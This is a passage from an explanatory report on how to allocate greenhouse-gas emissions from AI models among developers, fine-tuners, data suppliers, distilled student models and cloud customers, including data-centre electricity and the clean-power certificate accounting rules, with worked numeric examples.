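The base model's share matters even more when a company fine-tunes a model for others to use. Suppose a medical software company trains the base model further on clinical texts, which emits 500 tonnes, and the hospital group uses this new version for its 10 trillion tokens. If the base model's training emissions are divided by tokens, the medical version inherits 1,000 tonnes, for a total of 1,500 tonnes, or 150 grams per million tokens. The other deployers carry none of the 500 tonnes. If the medical company published only its own emissions, its figure would be 50 grams per million tokens. The medical version would then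 appear to emit half as much as the base model, at 100 grams, even though it took more training.

Not every modified model involves new training. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Wang and colleagues found that many are re-uploads, conversions to another file format, or quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory. For training, these copies should count as the same product as the original, with their tokens added to the original's. A quantised copy may still need its own inference figure if it uses a different amount of electricity.

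It is harder to decide when a version with some new training becomes a new product. EU rules on AI use a computing threshold to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties, which is a different question. In life-cycle assessment, the more natural test is whether the model does a different job, because ISO 14044 allows comparisons only between products that serve the same function. The medical version would count as a new product, while a small update to correct mistakes would not.

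The choice affects the figures even when the developer updates its own base model. Suppose the base model has processed 50 trillion of its expected 100 trillion tokens when the developer releases an update whose training emitted 2,000 tonnes. The updated version then processes the remaining 50 trillion.

| Treatment of the update | Before the update (grams per million tokens) | After the update (grams per million tokens) |
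|---|---|---|
| A new model that inherits nothing | 200 | 40 |
| An extension of the original | 100 | 140 |

If the update is a new model, all of the original's 10,000 tonnes are assigned to the first 50 trillion tokens, and the rate for customers suddenly drops to 40 grams. Bashir and colleagues note that this approach keeps the accounts simple but causes such jumps. If the update is an extension, the 5,000 tonnes not yet assigned and the 2,000 new ones are spread over the remaining 50 trillion tokens. The developer then has to keep a running total and recalculate the rate with every update.

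The second row of the table seems fairer, since the updated version couldn't exist without the original training. Treating the update as a new model that inherits half of the original's emissions also gives 140 grams. Whether the update counts as a new product matters much less once a rule sets the share of emissions it inherits.

### SCI for AI's two scores

SCI for AI gives a model's provider and consumer separate scores, so it doesn't need to divide the training emissions. More than 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, took part in the workshops for the specification, according to the Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*

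Both scores use the same formula:

SCI = (E × I + M) / R

Here E is the energy used, I is the carbon intensity of the local grid, M is the hardware's embodied emissions and R is the number of functional units. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) lists the activities and units for each score.

| | Provider score | Consumer score |
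|---|---|---|
| Activities | Planning, collecting and generating data, training, evaluation, integration and testing | Inference, storage, monitoring, the user interface and connections to other tools |
| Unit for a language model | Training token, parameter or FLOP (one arithmetic operation) | Token processed |

Suppose the developer trained the base model on 10 trillion tokens. Excluding hardware, the developer's provider score is 10,000 tonnes divided by 10 trillion tokens, or 1 kg per million training tokens. A deployer's consumer score, using the earlier estimate for operation, is 0.30 kg per million tokens processed. The two scores can't be meaningfully added, because one is per token used in training and the other is per token processed for customers. Combining them requires knowing the model's lifetime use.

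In effect, SCI for AI follows the convention that only the trainer reports training. Deployers' scores exclude training emissions, so thousands of deployers can't each count the same emissions. But the provider score is a poor substitute for a total in tonnes, because it is calculated per training token. If the developer had used twice as much text and emitted twice as much CO2e, its score would be the same.

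The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) proposed linking training more closely to use by counting model development as embodied emissions, in the same way as hardware manufacturing. For hardware, the formula multiplies manufacturing emissions by the shares of the equipment's lifespan and capacity that a customer reserves. A customer who reserves half of a server for one year out of six takes one twelfth of the emissions from making it. The foundation's working group recognised that dividing a model's training would be more complicated and still needed a clear method. The specification the foundation ratified five months later instead puts training in the provider's score.

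The bank is a consumer when its customers use the chatbot, but it acts as a provider when it fine-tunes the model. The fine-tuned model has as many parameters as the base model, so if the bank's provider score covered only the 20 tonnes from fine-tuning, its model would look 500 times cleaner per parameter than the base model. A provider score for a fine-tuned model is therefore misleading unless it includes emissions from the base training or is clearly labeled as excluding them.

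The specification is new, and organisations calculate their own scores without any required outside check. Amadeus, AVEVA, Schneider Electric and Siemens were the first to try it in a training programme that began in June 2026, according to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Bootcamp*. One of them ran its software on another company's hardware. It knew how much data passed through the system but not how much power the hardware used, and it was unclear which company should supply that figure.

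## Data suppliers and models trained on other models' output

Data suppliers, such as newspapers and labelling firms, come before the base model in the supply chain, and deployers come after it. Suppliers might be responsible for part of the 10,000 tonnes that training emits, and the model's footprint might include part of its suppliers' emissions.

The standards assign data suppliers almost none of the emissions from training. A product footprint passes emissions from seller to buyer, so a newspaper's footprint never includes the computing a developer uses to train on its articles. Company accounts can also include emissions from a company's products after sale, under Scope 3. But training text is arguably an intermediate product, so a newspaper may be able to leave those emissions out, as the developer of an open-weight model may.

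Data suppliers seem to bear little or no responsibility for a model's footprint, whichever meaning of responsibility one prefers. They don't choose the size of the model or the grid it trains on, and removing one newspaper from trillions of tokens would barely shorten the training run. A newspaper that licenses its archive benefits, which is a weak case for giving it a small share. That case doesn't apply to a newspaper whose articles a crawler copied without permission, because it receives nothing in return.

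### The model's share of its suppliers' emissions

How much of a supplier's footprint belongs to the model depends on why the data exists. People wrote most web pages and books for human readers, and training is a later, incidental use, so this data resembles a by-product such as sawdust. If a sawmill sells its sawdust to a chipboard factory, a life-cycle analyst may assign the sawdust part of the mill's emissions, often in proportion to revenue. If the mill throws the sawdust away, the analyst assigns it no emissions, because ISO 14044 allocates them only to products, not to waste.

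If a data supplier's emissions are split by revenue, a developer that pays for its data gets a larger footprint than one that copies it without paying. Suppose a newspaper emits 2,000 tonnes a year and earns 2% of its revenue by licensing articles to AI developers (both numbers are invented). The developers would take on 40 tonnes, or nothing if they had copied the articles. The split also depends on disputed prices. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training data is worth 10 to 1,000 times what it costs to train the model. If developers paid publishers at anything like that rate, they would take on much more of publishing's emissions.

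Emissions are simpler to allocate when data is made specifically for AI. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ego4D, 3,670 hours of first-person video that 923 people recorded for this purpose. The recordings wouldn't exist without AI, so all the emissions from making them belong to the models that use them. Likewise, when a developer pays a firm to label images, all the emissions from the labelling belong to the developer's models.

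### Three recycling rules for a reused dataset

Developers often reuse datasets that others built for earlier models. This resembles recycling, where analysts must decide how much of the emissions from smelting the original aluminium to assign to a car part made from old cans. Life-cycle assessment has several rules for making this decision.

In a hypothetical example, developer A emits 100 tonnes collecting and filtering a dataset for its model, and developer B emits 10 tonnes adapting that dataset for reuse. Together they emit 110 tonnes. Without A's dataset, B would have emitted 80 tonnes building its own.

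Under the cut-off rule, the second user counts only the emissions from reprocessing, so A reports 100 tonnes and B reports 10. The avoided-burden rule credits the first producer with the net emissions that reuse avoids. Reuse avoided the 80 tonnes that producing a new dataset would have emitted but added 10 for reprocessing, so A subtracts 70 and reports 30, while B reports 80. A 50/50 rule, in its simplest form, splits the original 100 tonnes equally and assigns the reprocessing to B, so A reports 50 and B reports 60.

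| Rule | Developer A (tonnes) | Developer B (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Avoided burden | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| 50/50 | 50 | 60 | 110 |

The total is correct only if both developers use the same rule. If A took the avoided-burden credit while B used the cut-off rule, they would report 40 tonnes between them, and 70 tonnes would appear in neither footprint.

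Unlike aluminium, a dataset can also go to any number of users at once. If ten developers each saved 70 tonnes by reusing A's dataset, the avoided-burden rule would give A a footprint of minus 600 tonnes. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of billions of web pages, could claim a similar credit. Nioche (2024), in *The Environmental Impact of the Cloud*, argues that its free data saves many organisations from repeating the same work. This is surely true of some, but many researchers and start-ups that use the data would never have crawled the web themselves, so giving it to them avoided no duplicate work.

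The cut-off rule is the best default because it requires no guess about what other developers would have done. It works badly when the producer has no model of its own. All of Common Crawl's emissions would stay with the non-profit, although over 80% of the tokens that trained GPT-3 came from its data. For a dataset like this, it makes more sense to divide the emissions among the users, though this raises the same difficulties as dividing a base model's training emissions among deployers.

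### What researchers have measured

The choice of rule hardly matters for web crawling because the emissions are so small. Tailpipe, a company that tracks cloud emissions, calculated that Common Crawl's operations emitted 326 kg of CO2e in March 2025, when it crawled up to five billion pages. Storage accounted for just over half of those emissions. The total is about 0.003% of the 10,000 tonnes in the running example.

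Nioche estimates Common Crawl's footprint at 4.7 tonnes over three years, while Tailpipe's monthly figure works out to nearly 12 over the same period. Much of the gap is probably due to storage, which Nioche left for a later article. Without storage, Tailpipe's three-year total is 5.6 tonnes.

Both estimates leave out the electricity that websites use to respond to the crawler. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet, gives no figures but thinks the emissions from out-of-control crawlers are considerable, partly because some load every page in a full browser, including the images.

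After collecting text, a developer filters it, removes duplicates and converts it to tokens. For BLOOM, this work and the benchmarking together emitted 3.3 tonnes, which Wilson, Millard and colleagues give as 5% of the total. However, 3.3 tonnes is 5% of the 66.3 tonnes from the project's GPU electricity, so it is a smaller share of the full footprint. Most developers publish nothing on this stage. Meta's figure of 8,930 tonnes for its largest Llama 3.1 model excludes emissions from preparing about 15 trillion tokens of training text. Only 5 of the 61 works in *From Cradle to Cloud* cover dataset creation.

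Storage estimates depend heavily on how many copies people keep. Wilson, Millard and colleagues estimate that researchers trained about 46,000 models on ImageNet, a popular set of labelled photographs, between 2017 and 2025. By their estimate, the training used 5.46 GWh, and keeping one copy of the dataset per model for a year would use another 0.36 GWh. Wilson, Mair and colleagues estimate that storing the datasets on Hugging Face has used about 1 GWh on the provider's side but over 2,000 GWh on users' own machines. The larger figure assumes that users keep copies from a tenth of downloads for three months. Wilson, Mair and colleagues call this assumption conservative, but automated downloads may leave no lasting copy.

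Nobody seems to have measured the energy used in labelling. Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, 120 of whom label data, about pay and working conditions. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, well below the national average of $540, and 60 workers saw graphic content every day. Electricity use is probably a minor part of the harm from labelling. If 1,000 people each worked 2,000 hours a year on a 50-watt laptop (invented numbers), they would use 100 MWh, and generating it would emit 40 tonnes on the running example's grid. Offices and commuting would add to that.

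### Text written by another model

Generating synthetic data, or text that another model writes, takes far more computing than copying a web page. Microsoft's language model Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, around 40% of them synthetic, according to Wilson, Mair and colleagues. A common use of this text is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student takes less computing to run than the teacher.

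Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured each step of distillation on a single GPU. They took existing models of three sizes as students and trained them further on text from a teacher with 32 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained the same models on ordinary datasets.

| Student's parameters | Generating the text (kWh) | Training the student (kWh) | Whole process (kWh) | Training without a teacher (kWh) |
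|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10.6 | 5.4 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| 7 billion | 10.6 | 16.6 | 28.3 | 19.5 |
| 13 billion | 10.6 | 28.7 | 40.7 | 34.6 |

(The last two columns include preparing the data and evaluating the model.)

Generating the training text took 64% of the energy for the smallest student and 26% for the largest. A developer that reports only the student's training would therefore miss most of the smallest student's footprint. Distillation used more energy than ordinary training at every size, and the two larger students scored lower on benchmarks than ordinarily trained models of the same size.

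The student's training alone took slightly less energy with the teacher's text, so distillation can break even on energy if several students share that text. By Lambert and Luccioni's formula, this takes about 11 students of the smallest size, but only two or three of the largest. The cut-off rule would assign the first small student 16.7 kWh and each later one about 6, only because the developer trained it first. If the developer made the text for all of them, splitting the energy used to generate it equally is fairer.

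Generating the training data can account for an even larger share of the footprint when the student needs little training. In one test in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (Attieh, Mickus and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter teacher produced Spanish translations for a 0.6-billion-parameter student. Generating the translations emitted about 1,050 grams of CO2e, and training the student emitted 19 grams. Some developers now count both steps. *Compress-Distill* (2026), which trained small models on shortened versions of a teacher's reasoning, reports 567 kWh and 45 kg of CO2e for generating and shortening the text and training the students.

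None of these figures includes the emissions from training the teacher.

### Who takes on the teacher's training emissions

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes that a student model's footprint include the energy used to generate its training text, while all of the teacher model's own training emissions stay in the teacher's footprint. This applies the cut-off rule to models. The white paper compares the approach to recycled aluminium, whose footprint includes the reprocessing but not the original smelting.

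The white paper's rule works reasonably well for a teacher that many other customers use. Suppose the base model in the running example still processes 100 trillion tokens, but 4 trillion of them are training text for four students, a trillion each. At 0.30 kg per million tokens, generating each student's text emits 300 tonnes. If training each student emits another 500 tonnes (an invented figure), the rule assigns each student 800 tonnes. Splitting the teacher's training emissions by tokens would add 100 tonnes, for a total of 900.

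Now suppose the developer never sells the teacher and uses it only to write those 4 trillion tokens.

| Use of the teacher | Each student under the white paper's rule (tonnes) | Each student if tokens divide the teacher's training (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 trillion tokens for customers, 4 trillion for students | 800 | 900 |
| 4 trillion tokens for students only | 800 | 3,300 |

In the second case, the white paper's rule assigns the teacher's 10,000 tonnes to a product that has no customers. The four students' footprints total 3,200 tonnes, although making them emitted 13,200. The developer's annual accounts would still include the teacher's emissions, but a bank comparing one of these students with a small model trained without a teacher would see a figure for the student that is about a quarter of what it should be.

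The aluminium comparison fails for a teacher built for its students, because cans have a use before they are melted down. Such a teacher is more like a factory mould, whose emissions are counted toward the parts it shapes. The white paper describes a trained model as a capital good that produces output over its working life, which suggests that students should take on part of the footprint of the teacher's training, as ordinary customers do. Under its rule, however, a million tokens carry a share of that footprint if a bank's customers read them, but none if they are used to train another model.

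Attieh and colleagues assign a student model a share of its teacher's training emissions that depends on the teacher's purpose. The student takes on all of those emissions if the developer trained the teacher solely to produce that student, and an equal fraction if the teacher serves several students. In their tests on large language models, they set the share to zero because they couldn't reconstruct the teacher's training emissions.

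The share of a teacher model's training emissions assigned to its student doesn't affect which of the two has the smaller footprint, as long as both footprints include the teacher's training. The comparison then depends on how soon the student's lower operating emissions offset the emissions from distillation. In Attieh and colleagues' tests on English-to-Icelandic translation, this took between 285 million and 3.75 billion tokens when the system processed requests in batches. The share matters when the student is compared with a small model trained without a teacher.

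Splitting a teacher model's training footprint by tokens works for teachers that serve both customers and students, but it requires a forecast of the teacher's lifetime use and may understate how much a student gains from a relatively small amount of text. It also works when the student's developer is an outside customer. A provider that sells tokens often can't tell whether the buyer is answering questions or training a model, but if its published footprint per million tokens already includes training, the student's developer takes on a share even if the provider doesn't know how the tokens are used.

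## Dividing a data centre's electricity and the credit for clean power

A footprint per million tokens also has to include the electricity that runs the model. The running example has so far used 0.88 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. To calculate this part of the footprint, a provider has to decide which customers its machines were working for and how many grams of CO2e to assign to each kilowatt-hour.

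### From the chip to the cooling system

When one of the bank's customers types a question, AI chips in a data centre process it and generate the answer. A host computer with an ordinary processor and memory feeds them data. Other machines are kept on standby for a surge in demand or a breakdown, and cooling and power equipment serves all of these machines.

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured this electricity for Google's Gemini assistant. They listed every language model behind the app, including those that only sort and route prompts, and identified the machines that ran each one. They measured power at each machine's power supply, recorded its active and idle time, and used the site's PUE to add cooling and power losses. They then divided each model's electricity over a day or more by its number of prompts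 to get an average per prompt. For May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours.

| Where the electricity goes | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

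Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure, to match how many benchmark studies work. It counts only the AI chips, and only in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. This gives 0.10 watt-hours per prompt, so the full figure is 2.4 times as large. Counting more than the AI chips raises the figure by a factor of about 1.7, and including the other data centres raises it by a further factor of 1.4.

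The 0.24 watt-hours already includes cooling and power losses. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* derives its default energy per token for large providers from this figure and then multiplies by PUE, which counts that overhead twice and makes the result about 9% too high.

The median energy per prompt is also of limited use for dividing up emissions, because it can leave out much of the electricity used. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. They chose the median because a few models with long prompts or few users take a disproportionate amount of energy, which pulls up the mean. But a division of emissions has to include the electricity those models use. If 60% of prompts go to a model that uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt, 30% to one that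 uses 0.5 and 10% to one that uses 5, the median is 0.2 watt-hours and the mean is 0.77. A provider that assigned the median to every prompt would account for only about a quarter of its electricity.

The study puts emissions at 0.03 grams of CO2e per median prompt. About 0.023 grams comes from electricity, at a rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour after deducting Google's clean-power purchases. The other 0.010 grams comes from hardware manufacturing and fuel burned on site. Google's electricity emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method, which would make the total about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure.

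Elsworth and colleagues leave out training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. At the running example's rate of 100 grams per million tokens, training would add 0.05 grams to a prompt of 500 tokens, more than the whole published figure. Gemini's rate is probably lower, because people use it far more than the model in the example.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that Google is still the only leading developer to publish per-prompt figures in this detail, and Google still relied on the May 2025 analysis in 2026. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, but Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's company-wide electricity use, water use and emissions all reached record highs in 2025.

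### Charging customers for idle machines

The Gemini study divides each model's idle energy equally among that model's prompts. A prompt sent at 3 a.m. gets the same share as one sent at the busiest hour, even though the spare machines exist to handle peak demand.

Google Cloud uses a different rule in the footprint reports it gives customers. It divides the power a machine draws to do work among the services using the machine, in proportion to their processor time that hour. It divides idle power according to how much processing, memory and storage each service has reserved. It then assigns cooling and power losses according to each machine's total energy use. A service that reserves many machines and rarely uses them therefore gets a large share of the idle power. This seems right, because the reservation keeps the machines switched on.

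Two details make the rule less suitable for AI. Processor time is a poor measure of energy use on a server where separate AI chips draw most of the power. When one service sells several items at the same location, Google Cloud splits the emissions in proportion to their list prices. If Google raised the price of one item and left the rest unchanged, that item's buyers would report more emissions for the same computing.

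The amount of idle energy to divide also depends on its definition. The Gemini study counts a machine's power as idle only when the machine has nothing to do, and idle energy by that definition is 10% of the Gemini figure. Han and colleagues cite measurements from Google's data centres in which "static" energy, which includes the base power a server draws even while it is working, makes up about 60% of what servers use. The two figures don't conflict, because they use different definitions and cover different equipment. But a provider could apply either definition to the same server and assign very different amounts of energy by reservation.

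Han and colleagues object to any rule based only on use or reservations. A cloud company has to buy and keep running enough servers for its busiest moment, so a job that runs then adds more to the footprint than the same job at night. Their method, Fair-CO2, approximates the Shapley value and takes these busy periods into account.

Suppose the software firm needs four servers day and night, the bank needs six by day and none at night, and the hospital group needs two only at night, to draft its letters. The cloud company keeps ten servers to meet daytime demand. The table shows three ways to divide those servers, along with their idle power and manufacturing emissions.

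| Rule | Software firm (servers) | Bank (servers) | Hospital group (servers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 5.0 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Each customer's own peak | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Shapley value | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Dividing by hours of use favours the bank, which needs six servers but leaves them idle for half the day. Dividing by each customer's own peak corrects this, but treats the hospital group as if its two servers added to the daytime peak. The Shapley value gives the hospital group a smaller share than the other two rules do, because the group can use servers that the bank leaves free. It still assigns the group one server, since the group would have needed two if it had been the only customer.

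Jobs on the same server also slow each other down. When Han and colleagues ran two scientific programs side by side, one took 87% longer than it did alone and the other 39% longer. A rule based on time attributes the delay that the second program caused to the first. Han and colleagues found that ignoring this effect can misstate a job's emissions by more than 30%. In 10,000 simulated schedules and 10,000 simulated pairings of jobs, Fair-CO2's results were on average four to six times closer to the exact Shapley value than those of existing methods.

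One of the programs tested was a Llama language model, but the tests used ordinary processors rather than the kind of hardware that serves most AI requests. The argument about peaks should carry over to AI chips, which are expensive and also have busy and quiet hours, but the size of the interference effect may differ.

### Shared batches and hidden calls

Providers usually group requests into batches, because a chip needs little extra energy to answer one more question in a batch. Suppose a chip uses 1 watt-hour to answer one question and 1.6 to answer eight together. An equal split gives each question 0.2 watt-hours. If the bank instead counted only the energy its question added to a batch of seven, it would report less than 0.09 watt-hours. If all eight customers did the same, more than half of the electricity would go unreported.

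An equal split is fair only if the questions are similar. If they aren't, the provider can again weight tokens by energy. Elsworth and colleagues also note that small batches are faster but large ones are more efficient, so a bank that pays for instant answers uses more energy per answer. Averaging over all customers assigns part of that extra energy to the hospital group, even though its letters could have waited.

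One request can also set off several calls to models. Before the bank's chatbot answers, one model may check the question for abuse and another may choose which model should reply. A further check may then screen the answer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* warns that a figure covering only the main call understates the footprint, and recommends counting these extra steps as part of the service. They may not appear on the customer's bill, so the provider has to spread their footprint over the tokens it bills for. When the provider routes requests between models, a customer that doesn't know which model answered can't apply that model's energy figure.

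Agents make many more calls, and the white paper estimates that one request can trigger from 5 to more than 50 as the agent uses tools, checks its work and tries again. At 0.24 watt-hours each, 50 calls use 12 watt-hours, and the total may be higher because the calls are often longer than a chat prompt. To estimate its footprint, the software firm therefore needs the token counts for every call its assistant made, including those whose results the assistant discarded.

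### Two emissions figures for the same electricity

Meta reports two totals for training Llama 3.3: 11,390 tonnes location-based and zero market-based. Both can follow the GHG Protocol's rules, which require a company with clean-power contracts to report its Scope 2 emissions both ways.

The 11,390 tonnes probably covers more than Llama 3.3. At 700 watts per GPU, the model's 7 million GPU-hours come to 4.9 GWh. Even if servers and cooling doubled that, 11,390 tonnes would mean more than a kilogram of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, which is worse than a typical coal plant. The total matches the sum of Meta's figures for its three Llama 3.1 models, which are 8,930, 2,040 and 420 tonnes. The 2,040 tonnes is for a model the same size as Llama 3.3 that also took 7 million GPU-hours, and it implies a plausible 416 grams per kilowatt-hour. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* bases its estimate of 10,000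 tonnes for training one leading model on the 11,390 tonnes.

The market-based total can be zero whatever the right location-based total is, because of clean-power certificates. Each megawatt-hour of renewable generation creates one certificate, and a company that holds a certificate can count one megawatt-hour of its own electricity use as zero-emission. If Meta holds certificates for all its electricity, its market-based total is zero, even though gas and coal plants supplied some of the power that trained the model.

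David Patterson, a computer scientist at Google, explains in an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that companies can buy certificates together with electricity or separately. Certificates bought separately can come from a distant part of the same continent and cover any hour of the year. They are cheap, and Patterson argues that they often do little to get new wind or solar farms built. In 2023, these separate certificates covered 58% of Amazon's energy use, 53% of Microsoft's and none of Google's. Microsoft has since said it will stop buying them.

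There is a stronger case that long-term contracts with particular wind or solar farms affect how electricity is generated, but they too can produce a large gap between location-based and market-based emissions. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 15.1 million tonnes of location-based Scope 2 emissions in 2025 and 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions.

Credit for clean power can make a trend in market-based emissions look like a trend in efficiency. Elsworth and colleagues report that electricity emissions per Gemini prompt fell 47-fold in a year. Energy per prompt fell 33-fold, and the remaining factor of 1.4 came from clean-power contracts and from where Google ran the work. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* mistakenly describes the whole 47-fold fall as a cut in energy.

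Market-based figures add up to a grid's total emissions only if other customers leave out the clean power that one company has claimed. Suppose a grid supplies 100 GWh, 25 from wind and 75 from fossil fuel plants that emit 40,000 tonnes, so the grid average is 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The cloud company claims all the wind power for its 25 GWh training run and reports zero emissions. If the other customers apply the 400-gram average to their 75 GWh, they report 30,000 tonnes, and nobody's market-based total includes the remaining 10,000. To avoid this, they need to use the "residual mix", the average emissions of the power that no one has claimed. In this example it is 533 grams per kilowatt-hour, which brings their total to 40,000 tonnes.

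### Giving clean power to chosen customers

A provider can shift emissions between its customers in a similar way. Suppose the cloud company uses 100 GWh on the 400-gram grid and has wind contracts for 40 GWh, so its market-based total is 24,000 tonnes. The training run used 25 GWh. The company can divide the credit for the wind power among its customers in several ways.

| How the cloud company assigns its wind power | Training run (tonnes) | Other customers (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
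|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to electricity use | 6,000 | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| To the training run first | 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| To the training run first, while others still use the average | 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 |

In the second row, the developer can advertise a carbon-free model although the cloud company has bought no extra wind power, and other customers' figures rise by a third. In the third row, the cloud company counts 15 GWh of wind twice, so 6,000 tonnes of emissions go unreported. An outsider who saw only the developer's figure of zero couldn't tell these two cases apart.

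*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends dividing clean power in proportion to use, and asks providers that publish market-based figures for individual products to disclose how they divided it. Google Cloud's method is close to this. It calculates the percentage of its electricity in each region that its clean-power purchases covered, and reduces every customer's location-based emissions there by that percentage. But the percentage comes from the previous year, so if AI demand in a region doubled and Google signed no new contracts there, it would understate customers' market-based emissions until the next update.

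Unequal shares of the credit can be justified when a customer pays for a new wind farm that the provider wouldn't otherwise have contracted. That customer's claim is strongest if the contract names the farm and the provider excludes the farm's output from the average it applies to other customers.

### Gas plants on site

On-site gas plants complicate these figures because grid averages leave them out. If on-site turbines emitting 500 grams per kilowatt-hour supplied half of the training run's 25 GWh, and the 400-gram grid supplied the rest, the run would emit 11,250 tonnes. An outside analyst who applied the grid average to all of it would get 10,000 tonnes.

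If the cloud company owns the gas turbines, their 6,250 tonnes are its Scope 1 emissions, so wind certificates can't cancel them. If another firm owns the turbines and sells the power to the cloud company, the same tonnes count as the cloud company's Scope 2 emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that no convention exists for passing the emissions from such contracts on to customers, and a cloud company might argue that its certificates cover them.

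If the cloud company owns the turbines and holds wind contracts for the power it takes from the grid, its market-based Scope 2 total for the run is zero. If it passes on only that figure, the developer sees none of the 6,250 tonnes from burning the gas. A figure given to customers therefore has to include Scope 1 emissions, as the figures in both the Gemini study and Google Cloud's reports do.

### The Scope 2 revision

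The GHG Protocol last updated its rules for purchased electricity in 2015. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it consulted on a stricter version of the market-based method. Under the proposal, summarised in its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), large organisations would have to match their clean power to their consumption hour by hour, so solar power generated at noon could no longer cover computing at midnight. The power would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the buyer's site. For electricity that contracts don't cover, a company would use the residual mix or, where no such figure exists, an emission factor for fossil fuels instead of the grid average.

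Patterson shows the effect of hourly matching with Google's electricity in 2023, which emitted 366 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 135 by the current market-based method. With hourly and local matching, the figure would have been 212, 57% higher than the 135 Google could report.

Most organisations would be exempt from hourly matching, and a legacy clause would keep existing long-term contracts eligible. A large cloud company would probably not qualify for the size exemption, but it might hold many older contracts, so its reported emissions could change slowly after the new rules took effect.

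Support for hourly matching was weak. According to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*, 22% of commenters strongly favoured it, and only 12% of businesses did. Many opponents argued that market-based figures describe what a company buys, so they need no physical link to the power it uses. Others feared that the cost and paperwork would put companies off buying clean power. Supporters replied that matching by time and place directs money towards new capacity where the grid needs it.

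In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches instead of settling on one. Its working group was due to resume in September. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported in July that the next consultation would come later in the year, with the final standard in 2027. By August, Nellissery and Todea's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (2026) gave the second quarter of 2027 as the earliest date for the consultation, which makes publication of the final standard that year unlikely.

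The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis. But *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that SBTi's new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. Google already tracks clean power with hourly certificates and is expanding their use (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

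The choice of rule can matter more to a deployer than the choice of model. Suppose the bank's provider runs on the 400-gram grid and has wind and solar contracts that match its electricity use over a year but cover only 70% of it when matched hour by hour. The fossil factor for the remaining electricity is 500 grams. At 0.88 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, the bank's 30 trillion tokens would account for the following emissions.

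| Rule | Grams per million tokens | Bank's total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 352 | 10,560 |
| Market-based, matched over the year | 0 | 0 |
| Market-based, matched by the hour | 132 | 3,960 |
| Market-based, if the contracted power can't reach the provider's grid | 440 | 13,200 |

In the last row, none of the provider's contracts count and the fossil factor applies to all of its electricity, so the market-based figure exceeds the location-based one. That would be harsh on a provider whose local grid has some unclaimed clean power. A published residual mix would make the result less harsh.

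The bank must also decide which figure to put in its own accounts. The GHG Protocol has not formally extended the two-method rule to Scope 3, which covers purchased AI services. Google Cloud tells customers that the market-based figure will probably be the most useful for their Scope 3 reports, while *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* advises reporting both. Providers have no agreed procedure for passing on either figure in a form that an auditor could trace to the bank's own use.

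The provider could avoid much of this uncertainty by also telling the bank how much electricity its tokens used and in which region. The bank's 26.4 GWh would stay the same under every rule in the table, and the bank could recalculate its emissions whenever the rules changed.

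## How reliable the published figures are

The bank can recalculate its emissions this way only if its provider publishes the electricity used per token, and no leading developer does that for each of its models. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Most of the available estimates come from outside researchers. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of the energy that AI uses to answer requests, collects 134 estimates from 13 sources. Researchers modelled 98 of them and measured 22. One comes from a company's own disclosure and another from a life-cycle assessment.

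### What four developers disclose

Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Meta have each published at least one figure for their models.

| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral AI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main figure | 0.24 watt-hours, 0.03 grams | 0.34 watt-hours | 1.14 grams, and 20,400 tonnes in total | 8,930 tonnes (largest Llama 3.1 model) |
| Unit | One text prompt | One query | One 400-token reply, and one model up to January 2025 | Training one model |
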